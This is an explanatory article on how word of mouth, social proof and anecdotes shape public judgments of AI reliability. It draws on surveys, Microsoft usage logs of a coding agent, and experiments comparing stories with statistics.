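# Word of mouth and social proof in how the public judges the reliability of AI systems

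## What reliability means and how people come to hear about it

Word of mouth is information about a product that people share with each other, in person or online, without being paid to. It has long influenced which films people see and which doctor they choose, and it now influences what the public thinks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, self-driving cars, and programs that read medical scans. Developers and researchers test these systems on large sets of cases, but few members of the public read the results. Most people have to decide how far to trust a system from a colleague's story, a video clip, or the fact that everyone in the office seems to use it.

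Many people judge the reliability of AI systems with little or no experience of using them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). It found that 87% had heard at least a little about chatbots and 49% used them. Among non-users, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. Nearly four in ten American adults therefore hold a view on the accuracy of chatbots without using them. Some of them probably tried a chatbot once and gave up, and the rest got their view from other people.

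### One system, many reliabilities

Reliability is the fraction of attempts at a stated kind of task that a system completes correctly under stated conditions, so a reliability figure is meaningless unless the task is specified.

A chatbot's reliability varies by task, so its average success rate depends on what each person asks it to do. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at each task, a chatbot turns a blunt email into a polite one 98 times, gives the correct maximum daily dose of a common medicine 90 times, and lists only real court decisions in support of a legal argument 60 times. An office manager whose requests are 80% emails, 15% medicines and 5% court decisions would see it succeed about 95% of the time (0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 60). A paralegal with 10% emails, 10% medicines and 80% court decisions would see about 67%. If they compared experiences, they would disagree about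 how reliable the chatbot is, even if both described their experience accurately.

A chatbot's reliability depends on the conditions as much as on the task. The same chatbot may do better when it can search the web, or worse in Welsh than in English, and a story from last year may be about a model the company has since replaced. People who pass on a story usually leave out these details.

Researchers also use the broader word "trustworthiness". In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the literature uses it to mean either a property the system has or a property people perceive in it. Reliability is a property of the system and doesn't change with what people believe about it.

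### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is using its output or following its advice. The two often occur together, but researchers have good reason to measure them separately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did so in *From tools to thieves*, asking some 12,000 Americans about their trust in AI and, with different questions, about their willingness to adopt it.

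Convenience is one reason people may rely heavily on a source even when they trust others more. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about six sources of information on six topics. On health, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. On most topics, experts, online search, and friends and family scored higher than chatbots, while newspapers, television and social media scored lower. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may well choose a more easily reached source they trust enough over one they trust more. For example, a chatbot can answer a health question when a friend with medical knowledge is asleep or an expert has a waiting list.

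Differences in wording probably also explain much of the gap between surveys on trust. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 89% of respondents reported limited trust, distrust or uncertainty about AI results, while majorities in the British survey reported trust. Someone who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" counts as trusting in the British survey but falls among the 89% in the other. Only 18% of the British respondents trusted chatbots "very much" on health, which is fairly close to the remaining 11% in the other survey.

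Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability on each task. The usual reference for the idea is a 2004 paper on trust in automation by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. If the paralegal expects 95 of 100 lists of court decisions to be sound and only 60 are, that is over-trust. If a neighbour reads about a lawyer embarrassed by a chatbot's invented cases, and therefore expects it to botch half of all polite emails, that is under-trust. One person can easily do both with the same system, since someone who judges it as "good" or "bad" in general will expect too much of it on some tasks and too little on others.

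Cheng and colleagues list over-reliance and inaccurate expectations as harms of one error, and under-use and missed chances to improve people's lives as harms of the other. Which error is worse depends on the task, and trust and reliance can differ here too. A person who knows exactly how reliable the invented chatbot is might still check every dose but send the emails without reading them, because a wrong dose can put someone in hospital.

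A trust survey cannot by itself show whether people's trust is well calibrated. The 67% who trust chatbots on health may trust them too much, too little or about right, depending on what they ask and how often the answers are correct, and nobody measured either. Enock and Margetts found that use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, with weekly users having 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic. Experience may teach people that the systems work, but trusting people may also be more likely to become users, and users may fail to notice mistakes. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

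### The evidence that reaches the public

People cite a fairly short list of sources when they explain why they trust or distrust AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) sorted Reddit discussions with a classifier whose options included personal experience, reports from media or experts, online discussion, and the experiences of friends, family and colleagues. Interviews with workers show the same mixture. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one participant learned of new possibilities from posts LinkedIn showed her, and others swapped tools with colleagues, sometimes in a weekly meeting.

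When judging reliability, it helps to sort evidence by who picked the cases and what happened to the failures, rather than by its source.

| Kind of evidence | Who chose the cases | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | The user, by asking what they needed | They count if the user notices and remembers them |
| Anecdote: an account of one case, or a few | The teller | The teller may pick a failure or a success; the ordinary cases drop out |
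| Demonstration: a showing of the system at work | The shower, who also picks the recording | They usually stay off the screen |
| Recommendation from a friend or colleague | The friend's own work and habits | They blur into an overall impression |
| Popularity figure, such as number of users | Nobody; it contains no cases | It has no place for them |
| Rating, such as stars or votes | Whoever bothered to rate | They count if the people who met them left a rating |
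| Systematic evaluation: a test on a set of cases fixed in advance | The tester, before seeing any results | They all count |

Every row except the last is open to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people hear about differ from the cases that occur. A company's launch video will favour successes, while a newspaper looking for a funny story about AI will favour failures. An anecdote does prove that something can happen, which is sometimes all one needs to know.

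The last row also has a weakness. A tester who fixes the cases in advance and counts every failure may still have picked tasks unlike the reader's. In that case, a friend in the same job with a similar mix of requests could be a better guide. Readers' own use covers exactly the right tasks, but it reveals only the failures they notice.

### Social proof and the two-step flow

Social proof is taking other people's use or approval of something as evidence that it is good. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised the term in his 1984 book *Influence*, with examples such as laugh tracks in television comedies and the banknotes that bartenders put in their own tip jars at the start of an evening. Relying on social proof is often sensible. If a thousand people have each tried a restaurant and keep going back, the food is probably fine. Social proof is misleading when those people know no more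 than the newcomer does, for instance when they are all copying one another, which economists call an information cascade.

Researchers were studying how opinions pass from person to person long before AI. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during a presidential campaign to find out how they made up their minds. Elihu Katz, his student and collaborator, writes in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that few voters changed their minds, and those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. The team proposed that ideas travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders", ordinary people who follow a subject closely, and from them to everyone else. Interviewers under the sociologist C. Wright Mills then asked women in Decatur, Illinois, who had influenced their choices in food, fashion, films and politics,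 and tracked down the people they named. Katz and Lazarsfeld reported the results in their 1955 book *Personal Influence*. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), a review of the studies up to then, found the hypothesis largely corroborated and considerably refined.

Katz lists several ways later work further refined the two-step model: two steps are probably too few, leaders and followers often swap roles, influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, and opinion leaders can help a new thing spread or lead resistance to it.

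The study that comes closest to judging an AI system looked at how doctors came to prescribe a new antibiotic. Katz and two colleagues interviewed the relevant doctors in four Midwestern towns, asked them to name their closest colleagues, and searched pharmacy records for the date of each doctor's first prescription. Doctors typically first heard of the drug from the company's representative, then got opinions from colleagues, and a journal article confirmed what they had heard. People choosing a chatbot get plenty of company news and opinions from people they know, but seldom look for published research to confirm them.

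### How innovations spread

Everett Rogers built the most widely used account of how new things spread. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) concluded that most people judge an innovation by the subjective opinions of people like themselves who already use it, rather than by scientific studies of its consequences. Such studies carry some weight with the very first people to adopt it. Unlike a brochure, these "near-peers" can tell someone what the innovation would do for them in their own situation.

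Relying on someone else's experience works when the situations match. Rogers cites a study of a Dutch farming community in which 38% of all farms were smaller than fifty acres, but only 3% of the opinion leaders had farms that small. The leaders bought tractors and milking machines, which were profitable on their land. The small farmers copied them, but would have done better to grow horticultural crops instead. An office manager's praise for a chatbot can mislead a paralegal in the same way, even if the manager doesn't exaggerate.

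Rogers grouped people by when they start using an innovation, dividing the bell curve of adoption dates at its mean and at fixed distances from it. Innovators are the first 2.5%, people who enjoy risk and can afford a loss. Early adopters, the next 13.5%, are the people their neighbours check with. The early majority (34%) deliberate for some time, and the late majority (34%) wait until most others have adopted. Laggards, the last 16%, judge by what has worked in the past, which Rogers thought could be entirely rational for people who cannot afford a mistake. These are idealised types, and the same person can fall into different groups for different innovations, as the University of Wisconsin Extension notes.

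Rogers's percentages for each group of adopters apply only if everybody eventually adopts, and he admitted that the scheme breaks down otherwise. If it held for chatbots, which 49% of American adults use, the next new user would seem to be on the border between the early and late majorities, where the example of others does much to persuade people. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about seven in ten non-users in the Pew survey thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next year. Wide use also does not settle whether people ought to use something. Rogers called it overadoption when people take up an innovation that experts think they should reject.

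Rogers also found that, across the studies he compared, five attributes accounted for between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, habits and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Trialability is how far people can experiment with the innovation on a small scale, and observability is how visible its results are to others. All five are matters of perception, so reliability affects adoption only through what people believe about it, mostly as part of relative advantage.

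Chatbots have very high trialability, since many are free and a trial takes a minute. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026), a survey by the company Inflection AI of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week, found that they used or had regularly used 4.2 chatbots on average. This is a company's figure, drawn from an online panel of people who like technology, and it counts Apple's voice assistant Siri. Even so, the average for cars is very unlikely to be as high.

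Chatbots are also easy to show off, although Rogers thought that software spreads more slowly than hardware because its results are harder to see. His example of a visible innovation was solar panels, which a typical Californian owner showed to about six people. A chatbot's output is text or a picture, so a user can quickly copy it and share it with six people or with millions.

A chatbot's errors are hard for its users to spot. A wrong dose looks just like a right one, and the person asking usually asked because they did not know. By contrast, Iowa farmers in the late 1920s and the 1930s could try hybrid corn on part of their land and see the harvest before committing the rest. People do check what AI tells them. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, nearly half the participants described trusting it more after verifying its answers, and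 one was reassured that an answer was "almost similar to what the doctor told me". Comparing an answer with a doctor's is a real test, but it only covers questions the doctor has already answered.

Suppose a chatbot gets 5 in 100 answers of some kind wrong, each independently of the others, and its users notice one error in five. They will therefore see a mistake about once in 100 answers. After twenty answers, 82% of users will have seen no mistake, although only 36% will have received twenty correct answers. The other 46% will have received at least one wrong answer without noticing, and can sincerely tell their friends that the chatbot has never been wrong. Users who do catch a spectacular error can share a screenshot of it, and someone who has never used the system may see nothing else.

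## Measuring how much other people sway trust and use

To find out how often people act on what others say or do about AI systems, researchers have classified online posts, analyzed usage logs, surveyed people, and run experiments. Reddit posts suggest that friends and colleagues hardly matter, while Microsoft's logs suggest that colleagues matter more than anything else the researchers measured. These findings differ partly because the methods measure different things: reasons for trusting a system, first use, or continued use (retention).

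### Posts and videos

Content analysis sorts texts or videos into categories and counts them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* does this for 230,576 posts in 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2025. About 31% of the posts expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. A language model then assigned each post one reason from a list of six. Most posts in each of the three groups that expressed a view were based on personal experience, and hardly any posts were based on friends, family, colleagues or discussions on social media.

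Some of the labels are shaky. Five annotators read each post in a sample of 2,690, and the researchers kept 2,227 after running quality checks and dropping posts on which fewer than three annotators agreed. Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.42, which is usually considered moderate (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). On 39% of the kept posts, only three of the five annotators agreed. The disagreement affects the split between trust and distrust more than it affects the reasons, where agreement averaged 81%, so bad labels probably don't explain why friends and family rarely come up.

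A more serious problem is that the study drew on communities devoted to AI, its models and its developers, where people mostly go because they already use the systems. Someone whose cousin warned them off chatbots has little reason to post in a ChatGPT forum. Recording only one reason per post also hides other people's influence, because someone who tried a chatbot on a colleague's advice, liked it and wrote about it would probably be counted under personal experience.

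Each of these posts is also word of mouth for the people who read it. One user complained from personal experience that GPT-4 had suddenly stopped following simple instructions that had always worked, which readers received as an anecdote. The study measured only the writers, who can draw almost entirely on their own use even when their readers get nearly everything second-hand.

*Memes > Doom*, by a team at the newsletter Free Systems, covers about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative feeling about AI. The videos had more than two billion views in all. Language models sorted the transcripts, and the team checked samples by hand. The ratio of content embracing AI to content opposing it was roughly three to one. Weighted by views, 43% of the favourable content consisted of memes and visual effects, 25% was about careers and productivity,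 15% was about creative tools and 8% was about learning. The largest subject in the opposing content was the theft of artists' work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%.

Very little of this concerns reliability. An AI-made clip of a dancing panda shows only that a video generator can make one. The career and education videos come closer. In one, the creator describes using ChatGPT as a financial adviser to draw up a plan for getting out of debt. Viewers learn that a chatbot will produce such a plan, but not how often its plans are good.

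The three-to-one ratio also overstates approval. One reader of the article objected that the team had classified the creators' opinions rather than the audience's, and that people watch videos they hate or that an algorithm shows them. Another questioned counting memes as favourable, since people can use AI to make a joke without thinking well of it. Excluding memes lowers the ratio to about 1.7 to one, assuming the shares measured by views also apply to the ratio.

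### First use in the logs

Usage logs record what people do, regardless of what they say afterwards. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft's software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as use of Copilot CLI grew rapidly. Engineers type instructions to this tool in a text window, and it writes and changes code for them. The researchers had a list of every engineer who could have used it, so they could count those who never did, which is impossible with Reddit posts. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, because those engineers faced a different choice.

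For each engineer and each week, they recorded whether the engineer opened the tool for the first time. Engineers left the data once they had done so. If p is the chance that an engineer who has not yet tried the tool does so in a given week, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = week + division + the engineer's own characteristics + colleagues' recent use

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. The week term accounts for anything that affects the whole company at once, such as a holiday, and the division term accounts for lasting differences between divisions. The engineer's own characteristics are career stage, years at Microsoft, the number of code changes submitted before the rollout, and earlier use of Copilot inside a code editor. Colleagues' recent use covers the previous fourteen days and has three parts: the share of the engineer's regular code-review partners who used the tool, the share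 of engineers under the same second-level manager who did, and whether the direct manager did.

The researchers fitted a similar model of retention to the engineers who had tried the tool. They counted an engineer as retained if that person used the tool on at least five of the fourteen days starting with their first use.

| What the engineer had, compared with an engineer who had none of it | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
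|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of engineers under the same second-level manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Over a quarter of code-review partners used it | +54% | A similar rise |
| 60 or more days of Copilot in a code editor before the rollout | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |
| Two or more code changes a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

A rise in odds is easy to misread as a rise in probability. Suppose an engineer with no colleagues using the tool has a 2% chance of trying it in a given week. A 216% increase multiplies the odds by 3.16, which raises that chance to about 6%, and the 82% increase for the manager raises it to about 3.6%. For retention, if half of the engineers with no such colleagues kept using the tool, a 66% increase in the odds would mean that about 62% did, and the manager's 22% increase would mean 55%.

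Colleagues' use predicted an engineer's first use better than any of the engineer's own characteristics. Seniority made a modest difference: compared with mid-level engineers, junior engineers had 13% or 14% lower odds of first use and senior engineers about 22% higher odds. Years at the company made almost no difference.

Logs don't record why someone opened a program, though. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that an engineer may have admired a colleague's work, or may have concluded that a manager who uses the tool expects everyone else to use it. Neither reason requires the engineer to trust the tool. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their interpretation.

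### Telling influence from similarity

People who work together tend to be alike, and people who are alike tend to make the same choices. This clustering of similar people, which sociologists call homophily, can produce the same pattern as influence.

Suppose team A builds websites, where the tool is useful, and each engineer who hasn't tried it has a 10% chance of doing so in any week. Team B writes code for old hardware, where the tool is little help, and the chance is 1%. Nobody on either team talks about the tool. After three weeks, about 27% of team A and 3% of team B have tried it. In the fourth week, an engineer on team A who hasn't tried it has about eleven times the odds of doing so as one on team B, and also has a larger share of colleagues who already have. A researcher who saw only the logs would find a strong link between colleagues' use and one's own, even though no engineer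 influenced another.

Comparing engineers in the same week and division, with similar seniority, output and experience of Copilot, removes some of the problem. But the model doesn't account for the kind of project an engineer works on, or for shared events below the level of a division. For example, a manager could have sent a whole group to Microsoft's internal day of demonstrations and hands-on sessions on these tools, prompting them all to start at once. The researchers did measure colleagues' use before the engineer's first use, so the engineer cannot have led the colleagues by example. Murphy-Hill et al. say they cannot separate influence from homophily.

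Earlier research suggests that other factors can account for much of what looks like influence. Doctors' adoption of a new antibiotic in the 1950s has long been a textbook case of colleagues influencing one another. In 2001 the marketing scholars Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data, taking into account how heavily drug companies had advertised, and the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. In 2009 Sinan Aral and two co-authors studied how a mobile service spread among some 27 million users of an instant-messaging network. When they compared people with similar habits, similarity explained more than half of the apparent influence. Neither study shows how large the share is at Microsoft, but the +216% is probably closer to an upper limit on what colleagues caused than to an estimate of it.

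### What people think others do

Social proof depends on what people believe others do, and those beliefs may be wrong. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, the 474 students who answered the relevant questions estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. Of those students, 62.0% reported using it at least a few times a month.

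The close match between students' estimates of their peers' AI use and reported use depends on what "regularly" means. In the full sample, 82.7% of students used AI at least a few times a semester, and about 37% used it at least a few times a week. Students overestimated their peers' use by a wide margin if "regularly" means weekly, and underestimated it if it means any use at all. Contractor and Reyes reasonably chose a definition between these two. They also note that students estimated their peers' use for schoolwork but may have included other uses when reporting their own. Individual estimates varied widely, so the average can be accurate even if many students guessed far too high or too low.

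Groups of students that used AI more gave higher estimates of how many others used it. Students may judge from the people around them, or they may assume that others behave as they do. Believing that AI use is common may also lead students to use it. Contractor and Reyes say they cannot tell the direction of causation.

Students seem to misjudge their peers' AI use mainly when it is a use people disapprove of. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey at Dartmouth College by Bruce Sacerdote and M. Parris-Bacon, in which 66.4% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts and guessed that 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, 17.0% said they frequently used AI and guessed that 63.4% of their peers did. Students may overestimate how much their classmates cheat, or they may be hiding their own use.

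The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news outlet, described a similar gap at the University of Chicago, where 60% of 338 surveyed undergraduates said they used AI tools and 90% believed that the average student on campus did. The report suggested that students might be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. But the gap could exist without either, because the first figure is the share of students who use AI and the second is the share who believe that the typical student does. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, and the 90% were right.

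### Experiments on information about others

Experimenters can avoid the homophily problem by randomly assigning what each participant learns about other people. Randomly formed groups are alike on average, so a later difference between them must come from the information or from chance.

In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) asked participants to solve timed mazes for rewards. Participants could pay for help from an algorithm that they knew was imperfect, and the experimenters varied what they learned about it before deciding. Information about other people's earlier adoption affected participants' own adoption more than information about the algorithm's accuracy did. Participants who heard about others' use were also more engaged in the task and performed better, while those who adopted the algorithm with no information were inattentive and did worse.

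This is the most direct evidence that social proof can persuade people more than test results can, but it covers only two particular messages, and the effect of each must depend on its content. Reporting 99% accuracy would probably persuade more people than reporting 60%, and news that nearly everyone had adopted the helper would persuade more than news that a third had. People also have little else to go on, because a maze helper is unfamiliar and the stakes are small.

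When a crowd offers competing advice rather than endorsing an algorithm, people tend to rely more on the algorithm. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which 1,500 participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. They were told that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people, but it was the same in both cases. The experiments measured weight on advice, which is how far someone moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and their first guess. A participant who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

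In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised that weight by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the third experiment, half of the advice was 100% too high. Bad advice lowered the weight by 0.11 when people thought it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when they thought it came from an algorithm. People can therefore rely more on an algorithm than on a crowd and still reduce that reliance more when the advice is bad. These results don't contradict the maze experiment, where other people gave a reason to use the algorithm but no answers of their own.

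In *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Alsobay (2024) found that social information did not change trust on average. Participants made a series of decisions with advice from an algorithm. Some could talk directly with other participants, and some saw a summary of their peers' decisions, but neither kind of information had an average effect on trust. Alsobay also varied whether people received feedback on performance and explanations of the advice. Both kinds of social information changed how much feedback and explanations affected trust, though Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the advice.

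An average effect of zero can result from effects that cancel out. Suppose a run of poor feedback lowers trust by ten points among people working alone, but by only four among people who hear that everyone else is carrying on as before, while a run of good feedback raises trust by ten points in the first group and four in the second. Social information would then make people less responsive to evidence in both directions without changing average trust. These numbers are invented, and the real pattern may have been different. But a study that compared only average trust would miss any such effect, and calibrated trust depends on how far people respond to evidence.

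Parents choosing AI tools for their teenage children seem to follow others for reasons other than the quality of AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured parents' demand for unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork in experiments with real money at stake. *AI for homework*, a summary by ECONtribute, a German research cluster that took part, reports that parents would pay more for a subscription when more of their children's peers used AI. Yet in follow-up experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues found that information about other people's use had little effect on parents' beliefs about the quality of AI. Information about possible harms worsened parents' opinion of AI and increased their support for banning it in schools, but did not change their own demand.

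Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish social learning, in which people treat others' use as evidence of quality, from social pressure, in which people join in so as not to fall behind. These parents were under social pressure. Many would have preferred that no child had the tool, but wanted it for their own child as long as other children had it. At Dartmouth, 39.9% of students likewise felt that they had to use AI on assignments because so many of their peers did. People who rely on social proof take such use as a sign that a system works, so they may count users who never judged it reliable.

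### Fitting in and being seen

Other people also affect how a failure feels. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked British participants to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The newcomer could ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool, and saw which option either colleagues or a superior usually chose. In the story, the newcomer picked one and the client hated the report. The 245 participants who passed the checks rated the newcomer's regret from 1 to 5.

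| The newcomer used | Others usually used | Regret when the others were colleagues | Regret when the other was a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| AI tool | AI tool | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Analyst | Analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |
| Analyst | AI tool | 3.10 | 3.42 |

Using AI raised regret by about 1.1 points where consulting the analyst was normal, and by about 0.6 points where using AI was normal. The norm made hardly any difference to regret for someone who consulted the analyst. It also made no significant difference whether colleagues or a superior set the norm. This is relevant to the Microsoft logs, where the manager's use and the colleagues' use both predicted first use.

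Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that people imitate others partly to avoid regret. This is plausible, but their participants never chose anything, used no AI and saw only one outcome, a failure. The researchers based their design on an earlier study by Bogard and Shu, which found that a norm in favour of algorithms could turn aversion into preference. In their own study, the norm only weakened the aversion. The quality of the AI's advice was the same in every version of the story, so the comfort of doing what others do had nothing to do with reliability.

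People can also be discouraged from following good AI advice when others will see that they used it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers in the United States to categorise images for $10. After giving a first answer, they could adopt an AI's recommendation. A reviewer would help decide which 30% could return for double the pay. In one group, the reviewer saw only each worker's accuracy. In another, workers knew the reviewer would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

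Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and in 26.2% when a reviewer could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They followed the AI less often but did not become choosier about when to follow it, even though they knew the reviewer had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the reviewer already knew of their good record did not help.

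The workers' fear turned out to be justified. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and tied each rater's pay to the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. Raters marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Heavy users apparently came across as lacking confidence in their own judgement, even though following the AI made people more accurate.

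A wish to avoid judgement can also lead people to use AI more when the alternative is asking a person. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students rated human experts as more competent than AI but turned to AI more, partly because it spared them embarrassment. One student knew that AI makes mistakes, but could check things "without anyone judging me" and used it more than seemed wise. Students alone with a chatbot may rely on it too much, unlike freelancers under review, who rely on one too little.

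### Trying a system and staying with it

One way to reconcile these results is that other people get us to try a system, and we then decide from our own experience whether to keep using it. This fits the Reddit posts, whose writers judged the systems from their own experience, and the maze experiment, where people chose whether to pay for a helper. It also fits Alsobay's thesis, where peers didn't change, on average, how much people trusted an algorithm they were already working with.

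The Microsoft figures also fit fairly well. The link with colleagues under the same second-level manager falls from +216% for first use to +66% for retention, and the link with the manager falls from +82% to +22%. Engineers who had used Copilot in a code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute the lower retention to these engineers having a familiar alternative to fall back on. They seem to have compared the two tools and often gone back to the one they knew.

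But the link with code-review partners was about as strong for retention as for first use. Review partners may keep passing on tips after the first try because they see each other's code, or they may work on similar things. Retention here means use on five days out of fourteen, and two weeks is too short for an engineer to learn how often the tool makes subtle mistakes.

The two columns of the table are also hard to compare because only engineers who tried the tool can count as retained, and they are not a random group. An engineer who tries it when nobody nearby has done so is probably unusually keen, and keen people tend to keep using it. In a group where the tool is widely used, less keen people try it as well. That difference alone would weaken the link between colleagues' use and retention, even if colleagues did as much to keep each person using the tool as to get them started. The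 drop from +216% to +66% is therefore weaker evidence for the role of engineers' own experience than it seems.

Almog's experiment also shows that other people's influence evidently continues after someone first tries an AI, when others can see them using it. The freelancers were already using the AI and could learn from their own results, but having an observer still changed how often they followed it.

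An experiment could settle much of this by showing some randomly chosen people how many of their colleagues use a system, showing others nothing, and following both groups for several months, but none of these studies included one. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that other people have more influence on whether someone starts using a system than on whether they keep using it, but not to put a number on the difference.

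The number of people who still use a system after several months, when nobody is watching and they have an alternative, is more useful for judging it than the number who have tried it. Whether people try a system depends heavily on how news of it spread and on who felt left out. Continued use depends more on their own experience, although it doesn't reflect mistakes they failed to notice.

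## Weighing a single story about an AI system

Someone deciding whether to try an AI system may have only one story to go on, such as a friend's account of a chatbot that invented a court case. Economists have used fictional products and companies to measure how much stories change people's beliefs. How much a story should change someone's beliefs depends on how it reached them, so a story about the same mistake can be strong evidence or almost none.

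### Stories outlast statistics

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people about reviews of three invented products, such as a restaurant. Each review was either positive or negative, and participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. They knew that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%.

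For one product, participants then received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story. They learned whether one randomly selected review was positive and read six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a diner named Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter and resolves never to return. For the third product, they received no further information. Participants gave their estimates for the products immediately and again a day later, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people.

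| What participants received | Shift in estimate at once | Shift a day later | Remembered its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic about several reviews | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story about one review | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) found that statistics changed people's beliefs slightly more than stories did at first, but a day later the stories had more than twice the effect. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the effect of statistics faded by 73% over that day and the effect of stories by 32%.

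The participants' first reactions were about right. Someone who used the numbers perfectly and ignored the descriptive details would have changed their estimate by 22.0 points after the statistics and 18.7 after the stories. One review can justify such a large change because participants knew nothing else about the product and the researchers had picked the review at random. Participants' judgments became distorted overnight because they forgot the evidence based on many reviews faster than the evidence based on one.

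Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap between stories and statistics to interference in memory. When people try to recall what they learned about one product, memories of other products interfere, especially if they are similar. Percentages are easy to confuse with one another, while a detail like stale sushi is distinctive. Their follow-up experiments mostly support this explanation. The gap was close to zero when participants had only one product to remember, and it widened as the number rose to three and six. A day after participants read similar stories about the interiors of a bar, a restaurant and a café, the bar story shifted their estimates by only 1.25 points. Emotion seems to matter less, since people remembered 49% of neutrally worded stories, compared with 61% of one-sided stories and 27% of statistics.

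Interference between similar memories probably makes test results for AI systems much harder to remember, because companies publish many at once and most are percentages. Stories about chatbots that invent things also resemble one another, so people may well remember that chatbots invent things but forget which chatbot did it, or when.

The experiment suggests that people who read both a test result and a story about the same chatbot would forget the test result first. But no participant received a statistic and a story about the same product, so the experiment doesn't show what people would believe after reading both.

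People can partly prevent statistics from losing their influence over time. When Graeber and colleagues had participants imagine a typical review and write it down after receiving bare numbers, their beliefs still showed a shift of 7.3 points a day later, compared with 5.4 without the exercise. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they advise communicators to present statistics close to when the audience will act. People choosing an AI system can apply this advice by looking up the test results on the day they decide.

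### Stories that turn out to be irrelevant

Sometimes people learn that a story was wrong or was about something else. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured how much of the story's effect remains afterward. Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts rated each of four invented companies positively, again starting from 50%. For two companies, they learned only whether a randomly drawn analyst thought the company was good or bad. For the other two, they also got a paragraph of the analyst's reasons, such as praise for an exceptional leadership team. Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst meant a different company. They gave one estimate before learning which company the analyst meant and another afterward.

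If the analyst had meant a different company, participants knew nothing about the one they were judging, so the right estimate was again 50%. After a bare rating, their estimates were off by an average of 1.3 points in the direction of the rating, compared with 4.2 points after a story.

Half of the participants got the information in writing and half from a video of an animated analyst. On video, people were 5.2 points off after a story and 1.7 after a bare rating, compared with 3.3 and 0.9 in writing. A story therefore added 3.5 points of error on video and 2.4 in writing, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two formats (p = 0.298).

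An error of 4.2 points is small, but the stories were short, generic, and about companies that do not exist, and participants had passed a test showing that they understood they should ignore irrelevant information. Participants were still off by 4.3 points in a follow-up where they had to confirm that they had read whether the information was relevant, and by 3.5 points in another where they knew it was irrelevant before they heard the story.

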